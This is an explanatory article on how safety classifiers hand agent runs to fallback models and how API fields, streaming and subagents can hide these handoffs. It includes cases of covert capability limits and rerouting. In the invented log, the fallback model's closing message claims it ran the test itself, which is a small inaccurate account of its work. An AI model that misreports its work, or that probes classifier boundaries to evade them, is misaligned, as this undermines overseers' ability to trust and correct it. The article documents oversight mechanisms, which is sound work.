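# Hidden model handoffs in autonomous agent runs and the mode confusion they cause

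## Agent loops, safety classifiers and fallback models

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. A single run can involve more than one model, even if the user picked only one. Some AI services apply an automated safety check to every request and re-run flagged requests on another model, usually a less capable one, which then continues the task. A model handoff is any point where one model stops and another continues. A person who does not know about the handoff will keep supervising the run as if the first model were still working. Pilots have made similar errors with autopilots, believing the aircraft was in one state when it was in another, which aviation researchers call mode confusion.

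### One turn of the loop

In an agent loop, a model reads the record of the task so far and chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result joins the record. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a date-reading function fails its test, and to fix it. The orchestrator, the software that runs the agent and calls the model, sends the model this request with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model cannot run anything itself, so it outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The first call is to run the test. The orchestrator runs it, adds the error message to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. The model then requests the file that contains the function, then an edit, and so on until the test passes and the model writes a closing message to the programmer.

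The trajectory is the full record of a run, including its instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. A repair like this one may take ten steps; longer jobs take hundreds. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so it relies on the trajectory to continue from one step to the next. At step eight it works from the text of steps one to seven, whichever model wrote them, so the loop itself doesn't require the same model at every step. The requested model is the one the user or the orchestrator asked for. The acting model is the one that produced a given output, and it is usually the same as the requested model.

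Some runs have more than one loop. If forty other files use the date function, the agent may start a subagent to check them. The subagent makes its own model calls and builds its own trajectory. It may return only a short summary, so the main trajectory need not contain the steps behind it. According to *Refusals and fallback*, from Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, a fallback setting on the main request does not carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so developers have to give subagents their own fallback setting.

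### What a safety classifier reads, and what follows a block

A safety classifier is an automated check, separate from the answering model, that can block a request or a response. Anthropic's classifiers are AI systems smaller than the models they guard. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic revised its biology classifier. The company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, took comments from experts, produced training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. As a safety margin, the classifier also blocks some content that is very likely harmless, so some false positives, meaning blocks of harmless requests, occur by design.

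Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that these classifiers cover everything the model reads, including memory, web search results, files and content from connected services. This matters more in an agent loop than in a chat, because tool results that no person typed, and perhaps no person looked at, can make up most of the trajectory. For example, a file that the agent opens at step twelve can trigger a model change at step thirteen.

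A classifier's block also differs from a refusal by the model. For its own products, OpenAI distinguishes system-level measures that "block, slow, or reroute" a request from replies in which the model itself declines to help. After a refusal, the same model is still running.

The simplest outcome of a block is that the output stops. Google's Gemini API ends the response and returns a code for the reason, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. A program that calls Claude without fallback settings receives an ordinary reply marked as a refusal, and in Anthropic's hosted agent service the turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

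A block can also lead to a pause. If users of the Claude apps turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar system for GPT-6 Astra, meant to catch unauthorized actions by the model. A monitor can pause a task and ask the user of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review the action. If the task runs through the developer interface (the API), it stops instead.

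In a safety fallback, the service re-runs the blocked request on another model and the work continues. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it argued that an answer from a capable second model is a far better experience than an outright refusal, which is probably right for most users. But a fallback is also the easiest outcome to overlook, because it interrupts a run the least.

### Other reasons why the answering model changes

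Users sometimes switch models themselves in response to a safety system, so they know about the change. In mid-2026, for example, when a Codex request was waiting on an extra safety check, OpenAI let the user retry it on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models silently.

Services also route requests to save money. In May 2026, a customer of the code editor Cursor kept selecting GPT-5.5 after using up their plan's allowance for premium models. Cursor ran all the customer's requests, about 80 to 420 a day, on its cheaper Composer 2 instead. Cursor replied in *Switched to Composer 2 after reaching API limit on every request* that this was expected behaviour, but acknowledged that the notice was confusingly worded.

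Failover transfers work to another model or server when the first one is overloaded or out of order. Anthropic separates this from safety fallback, which only a classifier's block can trigger. If the requested model hits a rate limit, is overloaded or has a server error, the service returns the error unchanged to the calling program. An orchestrator may have its own failover rule, though, so a single run can include both failover and safety fallback. If the fallback model is overloaded, the service doesn't try it and the refusal stands.

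A version upgrade can change the model behind a name in the orchestrator's settings without changing the name. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that an alias, a general name for a current model, can later point to a different model. When a model is retired, programs that still request it have to switch to a replacement, as will happen when OpenAI removes GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model for security work, from its API on February 1, 2027.

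Some safeguards change the answers without changing the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was trained so that the company can adjust the point at which the model refuses, and that the model refuses a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a gentler safeguard for conversations that may involve suicide or violence, in which short notes on earlier warning signs lead the model to answer with more care. To an outside observer, such a safeguard may look much like a handoff, because the answers become more guarded partway through. But the requested model is still the one acting, so a search of the trajectory would not find a second model.

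### Where safety fallback was in use in December 2026

Anthropic had the most extensive system. Its rules differ by model and by subject, as the help page on the Fable models and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lay out:

| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology and chemistry | Frontier LLM development | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning |
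|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, no fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, no fallback |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked, no fallback |

"Dual-use" here means work that could serve medicine or weapons, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. "Frontier LLM development" means a narrow set of tasks in building the most advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed only after complaints to make its safeguards in that area visible. Two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also have classifiers. Flagged requests to Sonnet 5.5 can go to Sonnet 5. Anthropic's servers offer no fallback for Haiku 5.5, so developers must arrange the retry in their own software.

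The fallback targets have changed within half a year. At launch, Fable 5 sent biology requests and suspected attempts to copy its abilities to Opus 4.8. The service now blocks outright any attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Readers of an old trajectory therefore need both its date and the name of the requested model to work out which model probably took over.

Whether fallback is active depends on how the agent reaches the model. Automatic switching is on by default in the Claude apps, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the API it is off until a developer turns it on. Anthropic then chooses the fallback model by default, but the developer can instead name up to three, which the service tries in order. A single request may therefore pass through four models. Orchestrators built by others add their own fallback setting. Inspect, the software the UK AI Security Institute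 (AISI) uses to test models, has an option for fallback models and records which model served each output. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that the option works only on Anthropic's own API; on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Inspect ignores it and gives a warning.

OpenAI used fallback models as a cybersecurity safeguard in some products, but the full extent of its practice is unclear. In late November 2026, its help page for Daybreak, a programme of vetted access for security work, still listed a notice that a request had gone to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse, but did not name the model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that, earlier that year, sent high-risk Codex traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. For its specialist cybersecurity models in the API, however, the company responds to suspicious activity with an error or a temporary loss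 of access. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra checks that delay or withhold an answer without involving a second model.

ChatGPT used a similar method earlier, to handle distress instead of misuse. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the service had begun testing temporarily switching individual messages to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The following month, OpenAI said that these messages went to its reasoning models or GPT-5 Instant, depending on the user's selection. The switch was meant to produce a more careful answer, so the second model was not necessarily weaker.

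### How often it happens

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. OpenAI said only that it expected the Codex rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

The blocks fall more unevenly than such averages show. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, *JMIR AI*, 2026) provides the clearest measurement. The researchers took the alphabetically first 500 unique questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of health questions that people put to search engines. They entered each question once into Fable 5 between June 9 and 12, 2026, the first days after its release. Two reviewers independently coded every response as answered or sent to the fallback model. They agreed on 94.8 percent, and a third reviewer settled the other 26 cases.

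Fable 5 sent 243 of the 500 questions to Opus 4.8 (48.6 percent; 95 percent confidence interval, 44.2 to 53.0). The rate was 88.9 percent for questions about cancer, 79.3 percent for reproductive health and 68.0 percent for infectious disease. By question type, it ranged from zero for treatment to 63.1 percent for prognosis. For comparison, the team gave the 243 diverted questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 218. Adiniaev and colleagues concluded that the fallbacks followed disease vocabulary and the framing of the question, not unsafe intent.

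The overall rate is believable, partly because Anthropic has said it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The breakdown by question type calls for more caution, because an alphabetical sample groups together questions that begin with the same words, and the mix of types may not resemble what people ask in general. Anthropic has also replaced the classifier that the study describes. In August 2026 the company announced that the revised version had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own testing, and that it expected users to see the most improvement on everyday health and educational questions. A repeat of the study today would very likely find a much lower rate.

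The same concentration shows up in benchmark scores. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, then counted every refusal by Fable 5 as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, as DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported in June 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. Opus 4.8 had correctly answered the questions that make up this difference of almost 38 points, so at least that share of the test had gone to the fallback model.

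Anthropic's 5 percent figure is also harder to interpret for agents because it is measured per session. A chat session may be a single question, whereas an agent session can include hundreds of model calls. Heloir Yan raised this point in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* against reading the figure as reassuring. Hypothetically, if one call in a thousand led to a fallback and calls were independent, a run of 300 calls would have a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent, chance of at least one fallback. Real calls are not independent, because what an agent has already read affects later calls. An agent that reconciles invoices may never come near a restricted subject, but once an agent opens a flagged file, the contents stay in its trajectory and the classifier reads them again at each later call to the requested model.

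## What happens inside a run when a fallback model takes over

When a safety classifier on Anthropic's API blocks a call in the middle of an agent run, the orchestrator receives a reply with status code 200, the standard web code for a successful request. The refusal appears only inside the message, where the `stop_reason` field contains `refusal` instead of the `end_turn` that marks a finished answer. The `stop_details` field usually names the policy area, such as `cyber` or `bio`, and gives a short explanation. Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates does not detect these blocks. It advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert for any gap between the two counts.

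### Who makes the retry

In the simplest arrangement, the orchestrator adds a `fallbacks` setting to its request and Anthropic's servers handle the retry. If a classifier blocks the requested model, the API runs the same request on a fallback model within the same call, and the orchestrator receives a single response after a slightly longer wait. If the fallback model is overloaded and the refusal stands, the refusal includes a field with the name of a model that the orchestrator can try directly.

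Developers who name their own fallback models can give each one its own settings, such as a different limit on answer length, so the receiving model may differ from the sending model in its settings as well as its ability. The API can also change a setting itself. Only Sonnet 5.5 accepts the reasoning setting `between_tools`, and when a request with that setting falls back to Sonnet 5 by the default route, the API turns off Sonnet 5's reasoning.

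Anthropic's client library, which developers build into their orchestrator, can make the retry instead. This works on every cloud platform, and the library inserts the same markers into the response as the servers do.

Developers can also write the retry themselves. AWS's guide *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a discount on two kinds of retry. The orchestrator can resend the refused request unchanged, and Opus 4.8 writes the answer from the beginning. Or it can append Fable 5's partial answer to the request, and Opus 4.8 continues from where it stopped. Either way, the orchestrator has five minutes to claim the discount. The API handles the retry as an ordinary request to Opus 4.8, so the orchestrator has to record the handoff itself.

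### How the response records the handoff

An API response consists of content blocks, which may hold text, tool calls or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. After a server-side fallback, the response's top-level `model` field names the receiving model, which produced the returned message, rather than the model the orchestrator requested.

The content also includes a `fallback` block at the point where one model's output ends and the next model's begins:

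```
{"type": "fallback",
 "from": {"model": "claude-fable-5-1"},
 "to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"},
 "trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber"}}
```

The `from` entry lists the requested model under the name the orchestrator used, which may be an alias. The `to` entry always identifies the exact model.

A list called `usage.iterations` has one entry for each attempt, with the model's name and its token counts (tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure text). A requested model that declined appears as `message`, and the fallback model that served the turn appears as `fallback_message`. If every model in the chain declines, the last refusal also appears as `fallback_message`, so a program needs to check `stop_reason` as well to confirm that a fallback model served the turn.

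The list is also the billing record. The response's top-level token counts cover only the attempt that produced the returned message, so a cost report based on them omits any tokens the sending model used.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, recommend this list as the most reliable way to check whether a fallback model served a turn. They also warn that usage statistics will be wrong if an orchestrator attributes each response to the model it requested. The orchestrator receives all these fields, but that doesn't settle whether another observer can infer the acting model from them.

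### Blocks before the first word and in mid-answer

A classifier can block a request before the model writes anything or partway through the answer. The timing matters most when the orchestrator streams responses, receiving the output piece by piece as the model produces it.

If the block comes before any output, the stream starts with the receiving model. The opening event, `message_start`, names the fallback model, and the fallback block comes first in the content. In June 2026, however, the API sent no fallback event in this situation, according to Bricken and colleagues, so streams saved that month may lack the marker.

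If the classifier blocks the requested model mid-answer, the opening event has already named that model. The API closes the unfinished content and inserts a fallback block, and the receiving model continues from the partial text. Suppose Fable 5.1 has written "The test fails because the parser" when the classifier blocks it. Opus 4.8 then completes the sentence, possibly with a different explanation from the one Fable 5.1 would have given. An orchestrator that logs only the opening event will attribute the whole message to Fable 5.1. To identify the model that took over, it has to read the fallback block or the list of attempts, which arrives near the end of the stream.

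Without streaming, the orchestrator gets the message only when it is complete, and the API leaves out the sending model's partial output. The receiving model doesn't get that output either and answers from the beginning. The response looks as if the block had come before the first word, except that the entry for the declined attempt still shows how many tokens the sending model had written. In a streamed run, a block at the same word can lead to a sentence written by two models.

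### What reaches the receiving model

Most of the trajectory carries over. The API gives the fallback model the same request, so it gets the standing instructions, the task, and the tool calls and results from earlier steps. What it loses is the sending model's reasoning and parts of the interrupted response. For a streamed response that a classifier blocks in mid-answer, Anthropic sets these rules:

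| Produced before the block | Does the receiving model get it when it continues? | Should the orchestrator include it in the next call? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | No | No |
| Call to a tool that the orchestrator runs | No | No |
| Call to a tool that Anthropic runs, with its result | No | Yes |
| Call to a tool that Anthropic runs, without a result | No | No |

Web search runs on Anthropic's side, and if the sending model used it before the block, the receiving model finishes the answer without the search results and gets them only at the next call. The orchestrator must return the fallback block in its original position because the API uses that position to check the reasoning on either side. The API rejects a request that has reasoning from both sides if the fallback block is missing or in the wrong place.

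Bricken and colleagues point out that software cannot parse a tool call that breaks off halfway, but Anthropic's rule also covers calls that the sending model had finished. Some orchestrators may run each call as soon as it is complete, before the message ends, so a file could already have been deleted when the block arrives. If the orchestrator then follows the rule, the receiving model continues from a record that doesn't include the deletion. Anthropic tells developers to treat partial output as incomplete, which prevents the problem only if the orchestrator holds back tool calls until the message ends.

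In a long run, the lost reasoning probably matters more, because it includes reasoning from earlier steps. Each Claude model can read the reasoning of only certain other models, and the API drops whatever the receiving model cannot read. Earlier models cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning, which Anthropic lists among the changes in Fable 5.1 that can break existing programs. Fable 5.1 cannot read the reasoning of its successor, Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's migration advice. The API also drops Opus 5.5's reasoning when Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 takes over, and Sonnet 5.5's when Sonnet 5 does.

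A fallback model usually cannot read the reasoning of the model it replaces. It can see the earlier model's actions and messages, but not the reasons behind them unless the earlier model wrote those in its messages. For example, an agent may open a settings file at step five and conclude, only in its reasoning, that another program generates the file and would overwrite any edit. If another model takes over at step nine, it has the contents of the file but not that conclusion. Experiments are needed to measure how much such losses lower the quality of the work.

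### Sticky routing

After a fallback, the flagged content is still in the trajectory, so retrying the requested model at every step would mostly produce more blocks. Sticky routing avoids this by sending later calls in the same conversation straight to the fallback model that answered.

The API recognises a conversation by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The same text always produces the same hash. The API stores the hash of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages. When a later request has a fallback setting and begins with the same text, the API matches the hash and skips the requested model. It keeps this information for about an hour and applies it only within the customer's organisation.

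A turn that goes straight to the fallback model has no fallback block, because no model declined during that turn. The `model` field names the fallback model, and the list of attempts has a `fallback_message` entry but none for the requested model. Someone who searches a trajectory for fallback blocks may therefore find a single block at step 40 and miss that the fallback model also produced steps 41 to 90.

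Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort and tells developers to expect that the API may retry the requested model at any time. This is likely to happen when a run waits more than an hour for a person's approval. It is also likely when the orchestrator replaces the early steps of a long run with a summary to save space, because the hash should then no longer match.

If the classifier blocks the requested model again, the response contains a new fallback block. If the classifier doesn't block it, perhaps because the summary left out the flagged file, the requested model continues the fallback model's work. This is also a handoff, but the response contains no fallback block and looks like any other answer from the requested model.

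Orchestrators that use the client library store the choice of model in their own memory instead, and later requests that share this memory stay on the fallback model. Developers who write their own retry logic have to build something similar, and Bricken and colleagues advise them to set a separate flag that keeps the rest of the conversation on the fallback model.

### Why subagents need their own setting

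A fallback setting applies to a single request. According to Bricken and colleagues, it can't be turned on for a whole account or session, so each part of the orchestrator that builds requests has to include it. The setting is easy to leave out of code for retries, background jobs and subagents. If a classifier blocks a subagent without the setting, the subagent gets only a refusal, and the main agent may never receive the result it is waiting for.

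With the fallback setting, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the fallback model. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.1 starts three subagents to review three folders, one of which contains old security tests. The subagent that reads those tests may continue on Opus 4.8 while the main agent and the other two subagents stay on Fable 5.1. The main agent then combines three summaries, one of them from a different model. If the subagent returns only its summary, the main agent doesn't receive the fallback block, which stays in the subagent's trajectory.

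According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, subagents in Claude Code never stop to ask the user about a switch. If the user allows automatic switching or hasn't chosen yet, a flagged subagent moves to the fallback model, if there is one, and the session's model stays the same. If the user has asked to decide each time, the subagent fails, and the main agent receives the error and decides what to do about the unfinished task. Before version 2.1.318, subagents switched even when the user had asked to decide each time.

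A model switch in the main conversation can also spread to its subagents. A subagent that inherits its model starts on the model the session is using at that point. After a fallback, these new subagents should therefore start on the fallback model, even if their subtasks have nothing to do with the flagged content.

### How the apps differ from the API

Developers on the API have to request fallback and read the response fields themselves. In the Claude apps, switching is on by default. The user gets a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic, the model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Switching back may cause another fallback because the flagged message is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first.

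Claude Code shows its notice in the transcript and stays on the fallback model until the user picks another. A resumed session usually keeps the model it had, so a fallback on Monday can still determine the model on Tuesday. When Claude Code switches because a model is overloaded, the change lasts only for the current turn, and the next message goes to the original model first.

The switch can happen on the first request of a run. In Claude Code, that request includes project instructions and the state of the version-control system, and Anthropic says security or biology material in these can trigger a fallback before the user has asked for anything unusual. The fallback model may then do the entire job.

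Claude Code also keeps the flagged request's effort level, which controls how much a model reasons. A session on Opus 5.5 at its default level, medium, continues on Opus 4.8 at medium, although Opus 4.8 would normally run at high. Anthropic says the same level name does not mean the same amount of reasoning on different models. Users may want to check this setting after a switch.

After a biology flag moves a session from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, the next request that Opus 5's biology classifier flags ends in a refusal, because Opus 5 has no biology fallback of its own. In an unattended run, one false positive may thus leave the agent with a weaker model, and a second may end the turn.

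### Rerouting and error codes at OpenAI

When OpenAI rerouted requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, the user's own copy of Codex helped detect the switch by comparing the model name reported by OpenAI's servers with the one requested. *add(core): safety check downgrade warning (#11964)* (Matin, 2026), a February change to the Codex code, added a warning that appears once per turn when the two names differ, including when the model changes mid-stream.

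Programs that connect to Codex through its app server received the warning as an artificial user message beginning with "Warning:". Another change, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, provides a structured notice with both model names, the turn and the reason for the switch. The notice is similar to Anthropic's fallback block, but its only allowed reason is high-risk cyber activity.

The user's software produced the warning, so older versions might not report a reroute. OpenAI first included the warning in a test version of the command-line tool and promised it for all Codex clients within days. It also said that the API request logs would show the acting model. At that time, many of the checks applied to whole accounts, so the current request had not necessarily caused the reroute. OpenAI planned to apply most of the checks to individual requests instead.

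For the specialist cybersecurity models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's API instead returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, a single suspicious request can cause the error, which may arrive partway through a streamed answer. Other customers get the error when suspicious activity crosses a threshold and OpenAI temporarily withdraws access. If the customer's software identifies individual users, OpenAI may withdraw access from only one of them. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access, including agents working on unrelated tasks.

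An error is harder to overlook than a fallback because ordinary monitoring records it. But an orchestrator with a broad failover rule might treat the error as an outage and retry on another model. The orchestrator would then have made the handoff itself, and nothing in OpenAI's response would show it.

### A log of one run

The following log is invented, but its fields follow Anthropic's documentation. In it, a programmer asks an agent to repair the date-reading function from the earlier example. The orchestrator requests Fable 5.1, streams the responses and uses the default fallback setting.

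| Call | What the models produced | Model in the opening event | Fallback block | Entries in `usage.iterations` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to run the test | Fable 5.1 | None | `message`: Fable 5.1 |
| 2 | Request to open the function's file | Fable 5.1 | None | `message`: Fable 5.1 |
| 3 | Request to open the file of test inputs | Fable 5.1 | None | `message`: Fable 5.1 |
| 4 | Half a sentence from Fable 5.1, then the other half and an edit from Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 | After the first half of the sentence, category `cyber` | `message`: Fable 5.1; `fallback_message`: Opus 4.8 |
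| 5 | Request to run the test again | Opus 4.8 | None | `fallback_message`: Opus 4.8 |
| 6 | Closing message to the programmer | Opus 4.8 | None | `fallback_message`: Opus 4.8 |

The file of test inputs includes attack strings from an old security report. The orchestrator adds the file to the trajectory after call 3, so the classifier first reads it at call 4. It blocks Fable 5.1 after the model has reasoned about the inputs and begun its answer with "The fourth input fails because the year". Opus 4.8 gets the first three tool calls, their results and this partial sentence, but none of the reasoning. It completes the sentence with "has five digits" and requests an edit that makes the function reject such years. Fable 5.1 may have planned to make the function accept them, but the trajectory doesn't show whether it did.

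Before call 5, the orchestrator removes Fable 5.1's reasoning from the interrupted message. It keeps the first half of the sentence, the fallback block, the second half and the edit, then adds the edit's result. The API recognises the conversation by its hash and sends calls 5 and 6 straight to Opus 4.8. The test passes. In the closing message, Opus 4.8 writes "I ran the test, found the cause and fixed it", although Fable 5.1 ran the test first and opened the files.

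## When a handoff counts as hidden

In the run above, the orchestrator received a fallback block naming both models, while the programmer received the sentence "I ran the test, found the cause and fixed it". If the interface prints only the models' text, the handoff is hidden from the programmer, who has no sign that Fable 5.1 stopped halfway through.

Whether a handoff is hidden depends on the observer. It is hidden from anyone who is not told about it and cannot infer it from the material they have. An agent run has several observers: the person supervising it, the orchestrator, a main agent waiting for a subagent's summary, the receiving model, and anyone who reads the trajectory later. The orchestrator may have every response field, while the supervisor has only a terminal window and the main agent has only the subagent's summary.

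A handoff that the service reports but the observer overlooks is not hidden. For example, an orchestrator that logs only the first event of a stream still receives the right model name, so better software would fix the problem. When a handoff is hidden, the service never sends the name, and no software can recover it. A handoff recorded only in diagnostic logs that users must switch on is a borderline case. It seems reasonable to count it as hidden from ordinary users, since they have no reason to switch on the logs if they suspect nothing.

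### Degrees of disclosure

Services disclose changes to the answering model, or to its abilities, in different ways:

| Degree | What an outsider can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced at the moment it happens | That this step changed model, while the run is still going | The notice and label in the Claude apps |
| Readable only in metadata (fields and logs that accompany an answer) | The same, for those who have the metadata and look | A fallback block that the orchestrator does not pass on to the user |
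| Disclosed only in general documentation | That such changes can happen, but not whether one happened here | Fable 5's first safeguard for frontier LLM development, which altered answers without a handoff |
| Not disclosed | Nothing, except by comparing outputs | A reseller that runs a cheaper model under another model's name |

Investigators lose the most information when a handoff is disclosed only in documentation rather than in metadata. Metadata lets a person investigating a failed run work out which model wrote each step, while documentation gives them a rate at best. For example, knowing that safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions doesn't help them decide whether a particular run was one of those sessions.

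How hidden a handoff is can vary within one company's products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, describes notices in the apps, response fields on the API, and a third arrangement for some Claude interfaces, which always fall back automatically, with no option to turn this off, and emit a "session event" each time. That event goes to software, so whether a person learns of the handoff depends on whoever built the interface.

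### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software vulnerabilities.

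GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests for this. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, including the rerouting to GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on the day of the release, warned developers and security professionals that they "may be impacted by these mitigations" while the company adjusted its classifiers. A developer could have taken that phrase to mean refusals or a suspended account just as easily as a switch to a different model.

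A week later, a subscriber found the second model in a log. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, the subscriber reported working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning, until in the afternoon it suddenly became much slower and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on Codex's diagnostic logs, which recorded a completed response from `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` at 20:41 UTC on February 12. That name came from OpenAI's servers, so the Codex software on the subscriber's machine had received it but not displayed it.

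The log is good evidence of rerouting, but the slowness that prompted the search is not. Soon after the release, a user in OpenAI's forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* wrote that the new model seemed about three times slower than its predecessor, and wondered whether launch-day load was the cause. Anyone who took slowness as a sign of rerouting would often have been wrong. The Hacker News thread also doesn't show how many people missed the change, because users who didn't notice it had no reason to post about it.

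Some of the rerouting was the safeguard working as designed. But many of the checks applied to whole accounts, so a flagged account could lose GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming too. A bug also reportedly caused some users to be wrongly flagged for cyber abuse, and it appears to have been fixed within days.

OpenAI described the scale only as a "very small portion" of traffic, but that portion could still include a full day's work for a user with a flagged account.

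OpenAI let users regain the requested model by verifying their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people whose legitimate work might look suspicious. Companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI also asked users to report mistaken reroutes through Codex's feedback command. However, a later commenter in the *Ask HN* thread reported that the rerouting had returned even though they were verified.

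The other part was the new warning in Codex, which OpenAI planned to pair with a link to the verification page. The warning didn't stop the reroutes, but it showed them on screen instead of leaving them only in metadata.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, most of its new safeguards openly sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but the safeguard for frontier LLM development did not. That safeguard covered work such as building the systems that train very large models or designing the chips for them.

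The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the original passage from the system card the next day. The safeguard would not be visible to the user, and "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Instead, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by methods such as these:

- Prompt modification, in which the service changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity while it computes, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
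- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small part of the model or adds a small trained component to it.

Press reports differed on what the safeguard did. Futurism described it as quietly switching users to less powerful models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported instead that Fable would downgrade its own responses.

The system card supports Goldman. The first version does so explicitly, and the revised card of June 11 describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which Anthropic then replaced by forwarding requests to a less capable model. The card also says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in running copies of Mythos 5, though the launched version did not increase apparent distress. Such failures make sense if Anthropic was altering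 the answering model, and would be hard to explain if it had passed the request to another one.

The fine-tuning method is a borderline case because, strictly speaking, changing some of a model's weights produces a slightly different model. Anthropic treated it as the same model, and responses would presumably have carried Fable 5's name throughout. On that reading, the original safeguard involved no handoff, but its correction introduced one.

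By the afternoon of June 10, after a day of protest from researchers and developers, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson said, and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced a longer statement from the company's developer account. Starting that week, according to the statement, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time. The API would return a reason for each refusal, and server-side fallback would follow a few days later.

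Anthropic had estimated that the original safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Affected users could not find out that they were affected.

### The dispute over invisible safeguards

Anthropic argued that hiding the safeguard would allow it to be more precise. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", it wrote in the developer statement, and robustness takes time. If users can see each time a classifier triggers, people who want to get around it learn something about where its boundary lies, so the developer has to block a wide margin of harmless requests as well to stay safe. If the triggers are hidden, the developer can draw the boundary closer to the harmful requests, launch sooner and interrupt fewer legitimate users.

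There is some evidence for this. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The biology safeguard, which was visible from the start, was also far too broad at launch. But Anthropic narrowed it within two months, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and kept it visible, so visibility seems to delay precision rather than prevent it.

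The claim of "very few false positives" also rests on Anthropic's own count. Adiniaev and colleagues could tell which answers came from the fallback model, so they could show that Fable 5 had diverted almost half of their health questions. Nobody outside the company could have measured an invisible safeguard this way, and users it wrongly affected could not have complained about it.

Hiding the safeguard during use may also have done little against the people it was aimed at. Anthropic had announced it in the system card, which a large AI developer planning to use Fable 5 for its own training systems would probably have read closely. A student training a small model was much less likely to have found the one paragraph about it in the card's 319 pages.

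The most practical objection to hidden handoffs is that people cannot correct for a change they don't know about. A fallback notice lets users edit the request, try another service or check the answer more carefully, instead of assuming that a weakened answer is the best the model can produce.

In an agent run, the damage can spread to later steps. Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a training program, and a safeguard weakens its work at step 20. The agent tests a poor version of a good idea, finds no improvement and notes in the trajectory that the idea doesn't work. Every later step then starts from that false conclusion, even if the safeguard never triggers again.

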